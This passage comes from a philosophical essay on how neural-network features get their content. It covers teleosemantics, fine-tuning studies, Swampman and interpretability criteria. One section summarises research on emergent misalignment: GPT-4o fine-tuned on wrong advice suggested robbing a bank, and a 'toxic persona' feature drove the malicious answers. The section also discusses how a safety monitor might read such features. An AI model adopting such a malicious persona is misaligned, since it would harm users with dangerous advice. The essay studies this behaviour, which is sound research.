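Third, the unit may come to have different contents for different users. Suppose the horses always come to the gate at six in the evening, and the owners train the second output to release hay at six. Training might make this output depend on the horse unit, since the unit is active at the right time. If a horse then turns up at four, the label is right but the hay comes two hours early. We could say that the unit means "horse" for the labels and "six o'clock" for the hay, or that it only ever means "horse" and the hay machine relies on a poor inference from horses to the time.

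### How far back a function goes

If content depends on function, we need to know which part of a structure's history gives it its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the examples of penguins and emus, whose distant ancestors had forelimbs selected for flight. If that original selection determined function, a penguin's flipper would still have the function of flying and would always fail to perform it.

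The philosophers Paul Griffiths (1993) and Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) therefore defined a trait's function by recent selection. Penguins that swam badly have left fewer offspring in recent generations, so the flipper's function is swimming. Selection has not recently maintained the emu's small wing for flight, so it no longer has that function, even though it is still recognisably a wing.

For Griffiths, a trait's recent history is roughly a period long enough for the trait to have degenerated if nothing had selected for it. We can apply this standard to a network whose training program shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight loses 0.01% of its size per step and nothing restores it, the fraction left after $n$ steps is $0.9999^n$, which is 97% after 300 steps and doesn't fall to half until about step 6,900. By this standard, a fine-tuning run of 300 steps is too short to count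 as the whole of a connection's recent history, so whatever the connection did in pre-training still matters. If the program doesn't shrink weights at all, an unused connection never fades, and its old function might never lapse. The standard then seems too lenient for a connection that nothing has used since early in training.

Recent selection also requires variation. If all penguins had identical flippers for a while, selection couldn't favor some flippers over others, but we wouldn't want to say that flippers had lost their function. Peter Schwartz (1999) suggested that a trait keeps its function during such periods if it is still useful. A network with frozen weights is similar because its training has stopped. By Schwartz's standard, the horse unit would keep its function as long as its labels were useful. Selling the horses would then remove the function without changing the network,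 and if a stray horse at the gate activated the unit the next day, the unit would no longer represent anything.

Shea calls his account a "very modern history" theory, because functions can come from an individual's recent learning or from what has helped it to survive. He rejects functions based on future benefits because almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. This argument has less force against Schwartz, for whom present usefulness only preserves a function that past selection created.

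Old and new functions can also coexist and conflict. As Garson notes, the brain structures behind an addiction might be working properly by the standard of selection within the brain but not by that of evolution. So a reused structure can have more than one function even under a single theory of function.

### One state with two users

Shea argues that a single vehicle can have two contents if two processes use it differently. *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, makes a balancing movement when it feels pressure at its front end. This reflex would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives it forward also switches the reflex off. The signal means something like "move forward" for the muscles and "I am moving forward" for the balancing mechanism.

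He mentions another reading, on which the signal carries two instructions, one to move and one to leave the reflex off. He adds that in some animals the second process may receive a separate copy of the signal. Those animals would then have two vehicles with one content each, so no single state would be reused.

A state that is reused across tasks can keep the same content in all of them. The system for tracking rough numbers works for tones as well as for visible objects, and people can compare the two. Shea imagines training a person to press a button once for each object they see and to move a slider according to how many tones they hear. Shea prefers to say that the shared state represents number in both tasks, while another state records what kind of thing is present. Alternatively, we could say that the shared state represents the number of objects when it controls the button and the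 number of tones when it controls the slider. Shea's description explains more clearly how the person does both tasks and how they can compare tones with objects.

Reading the horse unit as "horse" for both of its users works less well. It explains why the labels are right, but it explains why the hay comes on time only if we add that the horses arrive at six. Shea looks for the condition that explains success most directly, so his theory seems to favour two contents, "horse" for the labels and "six o'clock" for the hay.

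A state can also keep content that nothing is currently using. Shea discusses an experiment in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to report either the main colour or the main direction of movement, depending on a cue. Neurons at the front of the brain tracked both properties on every trial, but only the relevant one affected the choice. Shea rejects the view that these neurons represent colour only in the colour task, because it leaves out how the same activity contributes when the task changes. So a feature that a fine-tuned language model doesn't use in one kind of conversation may still have its content.

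### Reading with older brain tissue

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced brain tissue for reading. Yet people who can read have a small patch of cortex, in about the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere, that responds strongly to written words. Neuroscientists call it the *visual word form area*. Garson uses it as an example of a structure whose function learning must have created.

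In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the theory of *neuronal recycling*, which says that learning a cultural skill reuses circuits that already did something similar, and that the limits of those circuits carry over to the skill. The patch of cortex used for reading lies in a part of the visual system that recognises objects. In monkeys, some neurons in the corresponding part respond to places where edges meet in a T or an L, and letters contain the same shapes. Object recognition also tends to treat mirror images as the same thing, which may be why children who are learning to read often confuse "b" with "d".

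The area does seem to matter for reading, since people with damage there may be unable to read although they can still speak and write. It also responds similarly to a word in capitals and in lowercase, so it isn't just matching shapes.

Michael Anderson argued in *Neural Reuse* (2010) that brain circuits commonly take on new uses without losing their old ones. He drew on more than a thousand brain-imaging experiments, in which a typical region of cortex was active during many different kinds of task. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in speech, but it is also active when people prepare a movement or recognise someone else's action. Anderson distinguished a circuit's *working*, the operation it performs, from the *uses* the brain puts it to. He suggested that the working may stay the same when a circuit gains new uses.

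Even if he is right, a structure can work the same way each time it is reused and still have different content. A calculator adds in the same way whether a farmer is counting sheep or pounds. The neurons that respond to a T-junction might likewise represent the corner of a table in one case and part of a letter in another.

Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin disputed the area's name in *The Myth of the Visual Word Form Area* (2003). They argued that it can't represent visual words in particular, because it also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch. They suggested that its contribution depends on which other regions it interacts with. If so, it would have different contents for the different regions that use it, although the tasks might all have something in common, such as a link between a perceived shape and a name.

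It is also unclear whether learning to read displaces an area's earlier responses. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who could and couldn't read. Better readers responded more strongly to written text and slightly less strongly to faces in the same area. But in a 2018 study, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten six-year-olds repeatedly during their first year at school. The patches that came to respond to words had previously shown a weak preference for pictures of tools, and they kept it as their response to words grew.

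The children's results fit Anderson's view better than they fit replacement. However, each point in a brain scan covers a very large number of neurons, and some of them may have kept responding to tools while others nearby began responding to words. The region would then have gained a second function even if no single vehicle had.

### What fine-tuning keeps

Researchers can test networks more directly, because they can measure both what activates an internal state and how that state affects the output. Fine-tuning might change either without changing the other.

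In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a case where both the structure and its content stayed much the same. They gave language models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B, an early open model, answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% by chance. Two versions further trained on arithmetic got 82%.

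The researchers found 72 *attention heads* in Llama-7B that did this work. Attention heads are components that move information from one place in a text to another. The researchers then replaced the output of every other head with its average. With only the 72 heads intact, the original model scored 66%. The arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%, just under nine-tenths of their full scores. When randomly chosen sets of heads were kept instead, the scores were almost zero.

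To find out what the heads carried, Prakash and colleagues copied their activations from one description into another. With one large group of heads, the model then named the object in the new list at the position the right answer had held in the old one. These heads therefore carried a position rather than the name of a box or an object, and they did the same in the fine-tuned models. The researchers also copied the outputs of the last group of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. This raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models, so the original model could evidently still use the improved signals.

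This is good evidence that content can survive fine-tuning, at least for this task. But the heads did the same job before and after fine-tuning, only better afterward, so the experiment does not test what happens when a structure takes on a new job.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, come closer to that. They studied a model that had learned to reason step by step. It often *backtracks*, abandoning one line of reasoning to try another, typically after writing "Wait". The researchers averaged its activations from about ten tokens before it backtracked and subtracted its overall average activation, which gave them a direction that marks upcoming backtracking. They then calculated a direction in the same way from the activations of the *base model*, the version from before the reasoning training, as it read the same text.

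The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would be close to 0. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. So the two models seem to respond to the text in a similar way, but only the reasoning model uses that response to backtrack.

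Ward and colleagues conjecture that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking. If it represented doubt about the last step, for example, the old content would have survived and a new part of the model would be using it, as with the horse unit that opens the gate. The evidence for any particular content is weak, though. The direction was active across much of the text and didn't predict backtracking well, and the experiment covered only one reasoning model.

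### Features that look new

Researchers also compare models before and after fine-tuning by looking for features that only the later model has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this method can make an old feature look new. They used a crosscoder like those in the studies of checkpoints to compare Google's small model Gemma 2 2B with its version fine-tuned for conversation.

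The trouble comes from the penalty that keeps the crosscoder's features sparse. Suppose a feature has a strength of $s$ in one of the models and an activity of 1. The crosscoder chooses a length $d$ for its direction in that model by lowering

$$(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$$

which is smallest at $d = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a feature with a strength of 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.6. If its strength in the base model is 0.35, it gets a length of 0 there, and so it appears to exist only in the chat model.

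Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much of the supposedly new direction they could find in each model's activations. In the example, the ratio would be 0.35, not 0. By such tests, most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were not really specific to it. A different crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features and has no such penalty, largely avoided the problem.

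To test whether the features from this second crosscoder mattered, they added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of an answer, adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%.

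So these features affect what the chat model writes. But the test used only the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't show whether the base model's later layers would have responded the same way. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose responses have changed, the limitation that the horse unit illustrated. For example, one of their features is active when a user says something false. The base model might have had a state for false statements in general, which fine-tuning narrowed to statements by users.

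Barez and colleagues recommend treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis. They describe one way to narrow the possibilities by adapting a sparse autoencoder in stages. The autoencoder trains first on the base model's activations for the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model's activations for the original kind of data, and finally on the fine-tuned model's activations for the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only in the last stage probably isn't due to the new data alone.

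Later studies also show a feature's effect without establishing its content. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a modified crosscoder on ten models that had learned narrow, known habits. One had been trained on invented documents about a Kansas abortion amendment. When the researchers strengthened a feature the crosscoder had identified, the model wrote that voters approved of the amendment, even in answers to unrelated questions. This is clear evidence that the feature affects the fine-tuned model's output, but it doesn't show what the feature responded to before fine-tuning.

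*Input* sensitivity can change more than raw activations suggest. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the raw activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.960 throughout, but the similarity of the sparse autoencoder features computed from them fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. A large component that never changes could explain part of the difference. For example, the activations $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a similarity of 0.99, but if the shared 10 is removed, their similarity is zero. The autoencoder may also have fit the new activations less well, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the features' contents changed.

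### A villain's voice in the model's own answers

The case that best separates the theories comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the features behind the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

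To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test prompts had risen most and strengthened each one. Ten had a particularly strong effect on bad behaviour. In ordinary text, the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

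Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, even though it had never been trained on the bad advice. Weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models made them better behaved. So the feature's effect on the output was largely in place before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the feature active in new contexts, including test prompts that contained no villains. This is roughly the reverse of the backtracking result, where the response to the text stayed similar but its effect changed.

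Training would use such a feature because making one existing character more likely lowers the error on thousands of bad answers at once, whatever their subject. Wang and colleagues got the same kind of misbehaviour using reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They suggest this works because the training uses a representation the model already has.

Suppose a user asks the fine-tuned model how to make money, and the feature becomes active. If the feature means "a villain is speaking", it seems to be mistaken, because the user is not a villain. But it might mean "the next words are a villain's", which would have been just as useful for predicting novels. In that case it is correct, because its activity helps make the next words villainous. It could also have become an instruction to answer badly, which can't be true or false.

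| What content depends on | What the feature now represents | Observation that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Original use in training | A villain's speech | Which examples strengthened the feature as it formed |
| Recent selection (Griffiths, Godfrey-Smith) | Both a villain's speech and bad advice at first, and later perhaps only bad advice | How fast the old connections would fade if nothing maintained them |
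| Continued usefulness (Schwartz) | A villain's speech, if the feature still helps with fiction | Whether switching it off makes villains' lines harder to predict |
| Recruitment (Dretske, 1988) | A villain's speech | Whether fine-tuning changed how later layers use the feature |
| What explains success in each task (Shea) | The same kind of speaker in both uses, or a different content for each | Whether another state marks who is speaking |

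The feature seems to have kept its old content when it was reused. It could already produce malicious answers before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, so that training doesn't seem to have given it a new kind of control. However, the original GPT-4o had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, so some of the feature's control over the model's own answers may come from that earlier fine-tuning and not from pre-training.

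Dretske's 1981 theory also has trouble giving the feature a new content. If every answer in the fine-tuning data is bad, then

$$P(\text{bad advice} \mid k) = 1$$

before the feature does anything. A signal can't carry information that was already certain, so the feature can't have learned to carry the information that some advice is bad. Mixing good answers into the data would remove this obstacle, but the feature would then have to distinguish the bad ones reliably.

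Shea's approach makes the most use of evidence that researchers could gather. The toxic persona feature might represent a malicious speaker in both novels and conversations, just as one state represents number for both objects and tones, while a separate state indicates whether the speaker is a character or the assistant. To test this, researchers could give the fine-tuned model a story in which a burglar threatens a kind assistant, and check whether the feature is active on the burglar's lines but not on the assistant's. If there is a separate state for the speaker, changing it should shift the malice from the burglar to the assistant. A safety monitor would then have to read both states, because a monitor that read only the toxic persona feature would also flag ordinary crime novels.

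## Whether content depends on history at all

The toxic persona feature affects GPT-4o's answers through the model's current weights. If the same weights arose by accident in another file, the feature would respond to the same text and lead to the same answers. So perhaps its content depends only on what it does now, and its training matters only as the cause of those weights.

The usual argument that content doesn't depend on history uses a case that the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, known as Swampman, talks and behaves as that person would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content comes from evolution or learning, his thoughts aren't about anything. Davidson accepted that conclusion, but many philosophers take it as a reason to reject teleosemantics.

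In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) defends teleosemantics but admits that its conclusion about Swampman is hard to believe. Perhaps Swampman can't think about the original person's wife, because he has never met her. But it would be odd to deny that he can tell that the water he is standing in is wet, or that he can want to sit on the dry bank.

A variation on the case gives some support to teleosemantics. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines that the duplicate forms while the original is having a heart attack. The original's heart is failing to perform its function. The duplicate's heart never had a function, so on the historical view nothing is wrong with it, even though both men have the same symptoms. If that is right, the duplicate's visual system can't make mistakes either. But many people would surely say that something is wrong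 with the duplicate, since he will soon die.

### A theory of what representation is

Papineau replies in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that teleosemantics is a scientific theory, not an analysis of the everyday concept of belief. We pick out water as the clear, tasteless liquid we drink, and chemists discovered that it is H₂O. We can imagine a world where a different liquid, XYZ, looks and tastes the same, but this is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, we pick out beliefs by what they do, and teleosemantics is a theory of which states actually do it, so Swampman shows at most that other states could have done it.

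Papineau used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would then be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau now thinks that we care about the role beliefs play, whatever fills it, so we would be right to spare Swampman. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe a patient who receives a silicon brain implant that formed by chance in the laboratory overnight. On the same grounds, Papineau thinks the patient has no reason to complain about the implant's origins if it works perfectly.

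Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that history doesn't make a state a representation in the way that being H₂O makes a liquid water. Water's chemical composition explains how it behaves. Water also covers 71% of the earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Schulte argues that a state's history is unsuited to explaining what the state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that history. Papineau replies that a historical property can unify a natural kind. But he concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works in the present, and that theories of function without history can be perfectly productive.

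Ruth Millikan gives a different reason for setting Swampman aside. Humans belong to a species, and many biologists define species by descent. By that definition Swampman is not human, so what we know about human minds would be true of him only by accident, if at all. Shea points out that a swamp human would fall off a cliff just as a real one would, and that this is no accident. Millikan therefore has to explain why generalisations about content depend on descent when those about falling do not.

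Papineau's reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. He accepts that believers formed by chance would threaten the theory if there were many of them. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that the objection can be restated without a fictitious creature. Chance duplicates are also easy to produce with very small networks. If each of the two weights in the network that learned to eat red things takes 8 bits, the network has only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible versions, and a program that picks weights at random will produce the trained version about once in every 65,536 attempts.

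This case probably wouldn't refute Papineau, because a network with two weights is too simple to represent much. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance that random bits match a particular setting of the weights is $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. If an engineer generates random networks and keeps one because it works, that selection gives the network a relevant history.

### Making the conclusion easier to accept

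Dan Ryder, who proposed the SINBAD theory of how brain cells learn, tries to weaken the intuition itself in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. He builds on Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves with the fuel level, but Dretske expects us to agree that it doesn't represent that level, because nothing gave it that function.

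Ryder compares the brain to a machine that takes in an object, makes a mould, shrinks it and produces a plastic model. If someone puts in a hat, the model represents that hat, because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. On Ryder's theory, the cortex models patterns in the world in much the same way, so all its representations need templates. Most people accept that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he has never met. Ryder argues that, for the same reason, he has no concept of red either.

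This is easier to accept because Ryder still allows us to assign "pragmatic" contents to Swampman's states. Swampman's brain matches his surroundings as well as Davidson's does, so we can say that he opened the door because he expected to see his mother. He even has beliefs and desires, since some of his states play the right causal roles, but these beliefs and desires can't be true or false.

The difference matters for explaining mistakes. Suppose one of Davidson's internal models fits elms and beeches equally well, but elms were its template. When he applies it to a beech, he is wrong. Swampman's model has no template, so there is no reason to say it is about elms rather than beeches. A researcher who labels a network feature only by its present behaviour may be assigning a pragmatic content too, and would then face the same difficulty.

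Ryder admits that his argument depends on SINBAD, or something like it, being the right theory of the cortex.

### Swamp systems that start to learn

Shea accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but thinks it can soon acquire some. He imagines a machine that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. It moves along the bench, stops at a place T, and returns there if someone pushes it away. If a random fault makes it stop somewhere else, nothing yet determines whether it has failed to reach T or succeeded in reaching the new place. But suppose there is a power source at T and the machine has recharged there a few times. Reaching T then helps to explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere is a failure.

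He uses two more machines to argue that present behaviour isn't enough. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so the objects bounce off its hand. A small internal change turns Catcher into Misser. If success were whatever a system now reliably does, the altered Catcher would succeed each time an object bounced off its hand. We can call this a failure only if catching has already helped the machine to survive or learn.

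This is a strong argument against basing content on reliable behaviour alone, but it applies less obviously to animals. Shea also describes two swamp monkeys: one grasps grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He holds that at first neither is making a mistake. But the second monkey will go hungry, and one could reasonably think this already makes its reaching a mistake. Shea limits his claim to simple systems and unconscious brain processes, and allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

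Lalor thinks very little contact with the world is needed. If Swampman follows a fly with his eyes and tries to swat it, the states guiding his hand are already about the fly. They wouldn't be if he kept being moved between planets before he could complete a single act of perception. Millikan and Karen Neander are stricter. They argue that a creature without evolved abilities can't really learn, but can only behave as if it were learning. Networks have no evolved abilities, so this argument would seem to rule out content in trained networks too, unless they can derive functions from their designers.

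Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that Shea's treatment of swamp systems could help with language models, which didn't evolve either. But a trained model is in a better position than Swampman because it has already learned from feedback. A chance duplicate of one, with frozen weights, is a harder case. It could answer questions for years without learning anything, and since it isn't an organism, continuing to run wouldn't give it functions on Shea's official definition. It might acquire them if people adopted it for a purpose, but its content would then depend on their intentions.

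Training the duplicate would help, but not in every case. Take the network that eats red things, whose red weight was 0.775 after two pairs of trials. If a chance duplicate gets one more red trial, its red weight rises to 0.8875, so feedback has started to shape it. But a network that happened to start with weights of exactly 1 and 0 would make no errors, and for every trial

$$\Delta w_i = 0.5\,(t-y)\,x_i = 0$$

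Feedback would never change this network, so on a strict reading learning would never contribute to what it does. But it would be strange if a network had to start out slightly wrong to represent anything. Shea could say that feedback still maintains the weights, because it would correct them if they drifted. This reply seems reasonable, but it relies on what would have happened as well as on what did happen.

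### Copied weights and accidental ones

Nearly every model in use is a copy, because a company trains one set of weights and then runs it on many machines. On a theory where copies lost their content, very few models would have any. But a copied file meets Kingsbury's conditions for copying. It resembles the original because of the original, and if training had gone differently, the copy would be different too. An accidental duplicate would have been the same however training had gone, or with no training at all.

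A copy can also share the original's history without behaving exactly like it. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which can change some of its answers. The accidental duplicate is a better guide to what the original will do than this compressed copy, because it behaves exactly like the original even though it has no training history.

With the complete weights $\theta$ and an input $x$, and ignoring any random choices in how the model produces its answer, the output is settled:

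$$P(y \mid x, \theta, \text{history}) = P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

In practice, nobody can run a network on every input that matters, so its history is useful evidence about how it will behave. If someone could, the history would tell them nothing more about its behaviour. Suppose two networks have each classified ten test pictures correctly. The first was trained in the ordinary way and usually gets 98% of such pictures right. The second was the only one of 1,024 randomly generated networks to get all ten right. If random networks answer as if by tossing coins, about one in 1,024 would get all ten right by luck, and the second network's chance of getting the next picture right is still only 50%. Although the two test records are identical, we should trust the first network much more.

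If we then discovered that the two networks had the same weights, we would lose our reason for treating them differently, because their histories mattered only as evidence about the weights. History is still essential for some predictions, such as what would change if engineers removed certain examples and trained the network again. Influence functions are used to estimate that change, but the question makes no sense for a network that nobody trained.

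*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, presents a choice between basing meaning on past optimisation and basing it on a thing's current structure. Its author is mostly willing to accept that Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything, because Swampman would require a thermodynamic miracle and so seems unimportant for AI safety. That reasoning is fair for large models. But the case tests whether history makes a state represent something or is only evidence of what it represents, and this question also arises for ordinary trained models.

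### What the past can do now

The philosopher Mark Bickhard objects that past events are outside the system and so can't affect what a representation does in it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya explain the worry with a row of dominoes in *What does it mean to represent?* (2022). The second domino's fall is enough to explain the third's, because it already includes whatever the first contributed. Likewise, flies may have triggered a frog's visual state for thousands of generations, but the state's present activity is what moves the tongue.

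Dretske can answer with his distinction between triggering and structuring causes. The state's present activity triggers the movement, while its history explains why the state has that effect. So history can explain a state's present effects without being one of their present causes. As Ryder notes, we can't give this historical explanation for Swampman.

Dretske's account doesn't show that history has to be part of content, because someone could accept everything he says about how a state acquired its present role and still identify content with the role itself. Bickhard's objection also fails to rule history out, because a property can be historical and still matter. A genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in where it came from, and we have good reasons to distinguish them even though a cash machine would accept either.

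Bickhard also objects that only an outside observer could know the history, and that this observer would already need representations. This objection is less convincing because, on the selected-effects theory, penguins' flippers had the function of swimming before anyone knew how penguins evolved.

He proposes instead that a state is supposed to indicate something if the system could in principle discover its own mistakes. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake may look again and realise the error. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya built a small simulated circuit that works this way. It infers salt from white grains, and if the grains then don't taste salty, error units activate and suppress the inference.

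By this standard, most image classifiers represent nothing. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya hold that an age-detecting network that labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old" has correctly indicated wrinkles, since it has no way to find out that the face is young. A model that reasons step by step may do better, because it can abandon an answer after checking it. But the ability to notice a mistake doesn't settle exactly what a state is about. If a salt substitute looked and tasted the same as salt, the circuit would never detect a violation, so its state might equally mean "anything white and salty". The units for "white" and "salty" also need contents of their own.

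### Possible causes and future learning

Jesse Prinz's theory combines a concept's history with what would trigger it in other situations. For a child's concept to mean "mouse", mice must be its incipient cause, meaning that encounters with mice led her to form it, and mice must also be what would reliably trigger it in nearby possible situations. The second condition helps narrow the content. The mice she learned from were also animals, but most animals wouldn't trigger her concept, so it doesn't mean "animal".

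But the condition about possible situations can't replace the historical one. On its own, it would make anything that would trigger the concept in a nearby situation part of the concept's content, which would include shrews again. So Prinz's theory needs history, and it gives an accidental duplicate no content. In *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), Marc Artiga raises several objections to the theory and concludes that we should abandon it.

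Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, rejects what he calls backward-looking theories, including Dretske's. He thinks that a state's content is, roughly, what the system is likely to learn to track as it corrects its own prediction errors. On this view, a child who calls a shrew a mouse could be wrong because her expectations about the animal will fail and she will learn to tell the two apart. The system's capacity for correction makes mistakes possible and, as Buckner emphasises, also limits them. The theory could apply to Swampman as soon as he exists, because he has the same capacity to learn as Davidson.

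Frozen networks are a problem for this theory. While the animal network's weights are frozen, it isn't likely to learn anything. If we count what it would learn once training resumed, what the unit would come to track depends on the data. If shrews had their own label, the unit would come to track mice, but if the people preparing the data labelled shrews "mouse", it would come to track both. The theory therefore works better for an animal that finds its own evidence than for a network whose training data someone else chooses.

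A theory could also base functions on present benefits, and Papineau describes two that do. In *success semantics*, a belief is true in the circumstances where the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires. The other theory keeps Millikan's idea that content depends on what the user of a state needs, but defines the relevant functions as whatever helps organisms flourish now. Swampman could count as mistaken under either theory if he drank from a puddle of bleach, and the second explains why a frog is wrong to snap at a pellet. But most networks have no desires and can't flourish, so the benefits would have to be to the people who use them.

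### Tests on the finished network

Researchers usually have to label features before this debate is settled. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria that they can apply to a trained model. By her criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property $Z$ if it carries information about $Z$, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent $Z$. The Othello experiments combined probes with changes to the activations, and the patterns they found roughly meet all three criteria.

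*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for identifying beliefs.

Even with the third criterion, the researcher still chooses $Z$. In the cow photographs, a state that responds only to greenery carries information about both cows and grass, and the network uses it to answer "cow". The state therefore meets the criteria both for $Z$ = cow and for $Z$ = grass. Harding's criteria can rule out properties that the network ignores, but they don't distinguish between two properties that the network could be using the same state to track.

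Under Timo Freiesleben's 2026 definition, which Ronge and colleagues quote, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems. Freiesleben's earlier preprint, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), aims to help researchers form testable hypotheses.

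The definition doesn't fully explain error. If a cow unit must be active for *every* cow, then a unit that misses a single cow doesn't represent cows, much as on the crude causal theory. False alarms, however, don't disqualify a unit, because the definition doesn't limit what else may activate it. Once we show it shrews, the mouse unit meets the definition for "mouse or shrew" as well as for "mouse". A unit that was active for every input and essential to every answer might meet the definition for almost any concept.

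Ronge and colleagues adopted the definition as a working hypothesis for features from sparse autoencoders. They reproduced the basic results of earlier work, in which changing a feature changed what a model wrote, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the context and how strongly they changed the feature. They recommend focusing on predicting and controlling outputs reliably, which depends on the weights regardless of their origin.

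Interventions can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so a unit that normally helps with addition might seem unnecessary. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs, then testing predictions that other explanations don't share. This would improve Freiesleben's second test, though it still couldn't distinguish between two contents that predict the same effects.

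Comparing networks with one another doesn't fix content either. Landau and Keren discuss the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 proposal that as models improve, their internal states converge because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. If $K_f(x_i, x_j)$ is the similarity that model $f$ assigns to two inputs, the finding is that

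$$K_f(x_i, x_j) \approx K_g(x_i, x_j)$$

for many pairs of models $f$ and $g$. Landau and Keren object that this doesn't show what the states represent, or how any of them could be mistaken. Two networks that both learned grass in place of cows would agree perfectly. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, in which much of the reported agreement disappeared after a correction for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models, although some local agreement remained.

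A trained network, its copy and its chance duplicate agree exactly by this measure, so if they differ in content, no comparison of their activations will reveal it. Nor, as Baker and colleagues point out, does information alone supply a standard for calling a state mistaken. The accounts differ in where they find one, and so in what they imply about a mouse unit that formed without any shrews in its training set:

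| Account | Trained network, weights frozen | Copy | Chance duplicate | Trained network's response to a shrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | Mouse, unless Fodor is right about shrews | Same, if content passes to copies | Nothing | Mistaken, unless Fodor is right |
| Shea | Mouse, if its success is robust | Mouse | Nothing until it learns or people adopt it for a purpose | Mistaken |
| Prinz | Mouse | Mouse, if causes can work through the original | Nothing | Mistaken |
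| Ryder, if SINBAD applies | Mouse | Mouse | Pragmatic content only | Mistaken |
| Bickhard | Nothing, if it can't detect its own errors | Same | Same | Not a mistake for the network |
| Buckner | Whatever it would learn to track, if anything | Same | Same | Mistaken if its own learning would correct it |
| Present benefit | Whatever its users need it to detect | Same | Same, once people use it | Mistaken if users need to tell shrews from mice |
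| Harding | Any property that passes her tests | Same | Same | Mistaken for "mouse", correct for "mouse or shrew" |
| Freiesleben | Any concept that passes his tests | Same | Same | Not settled by the definition |
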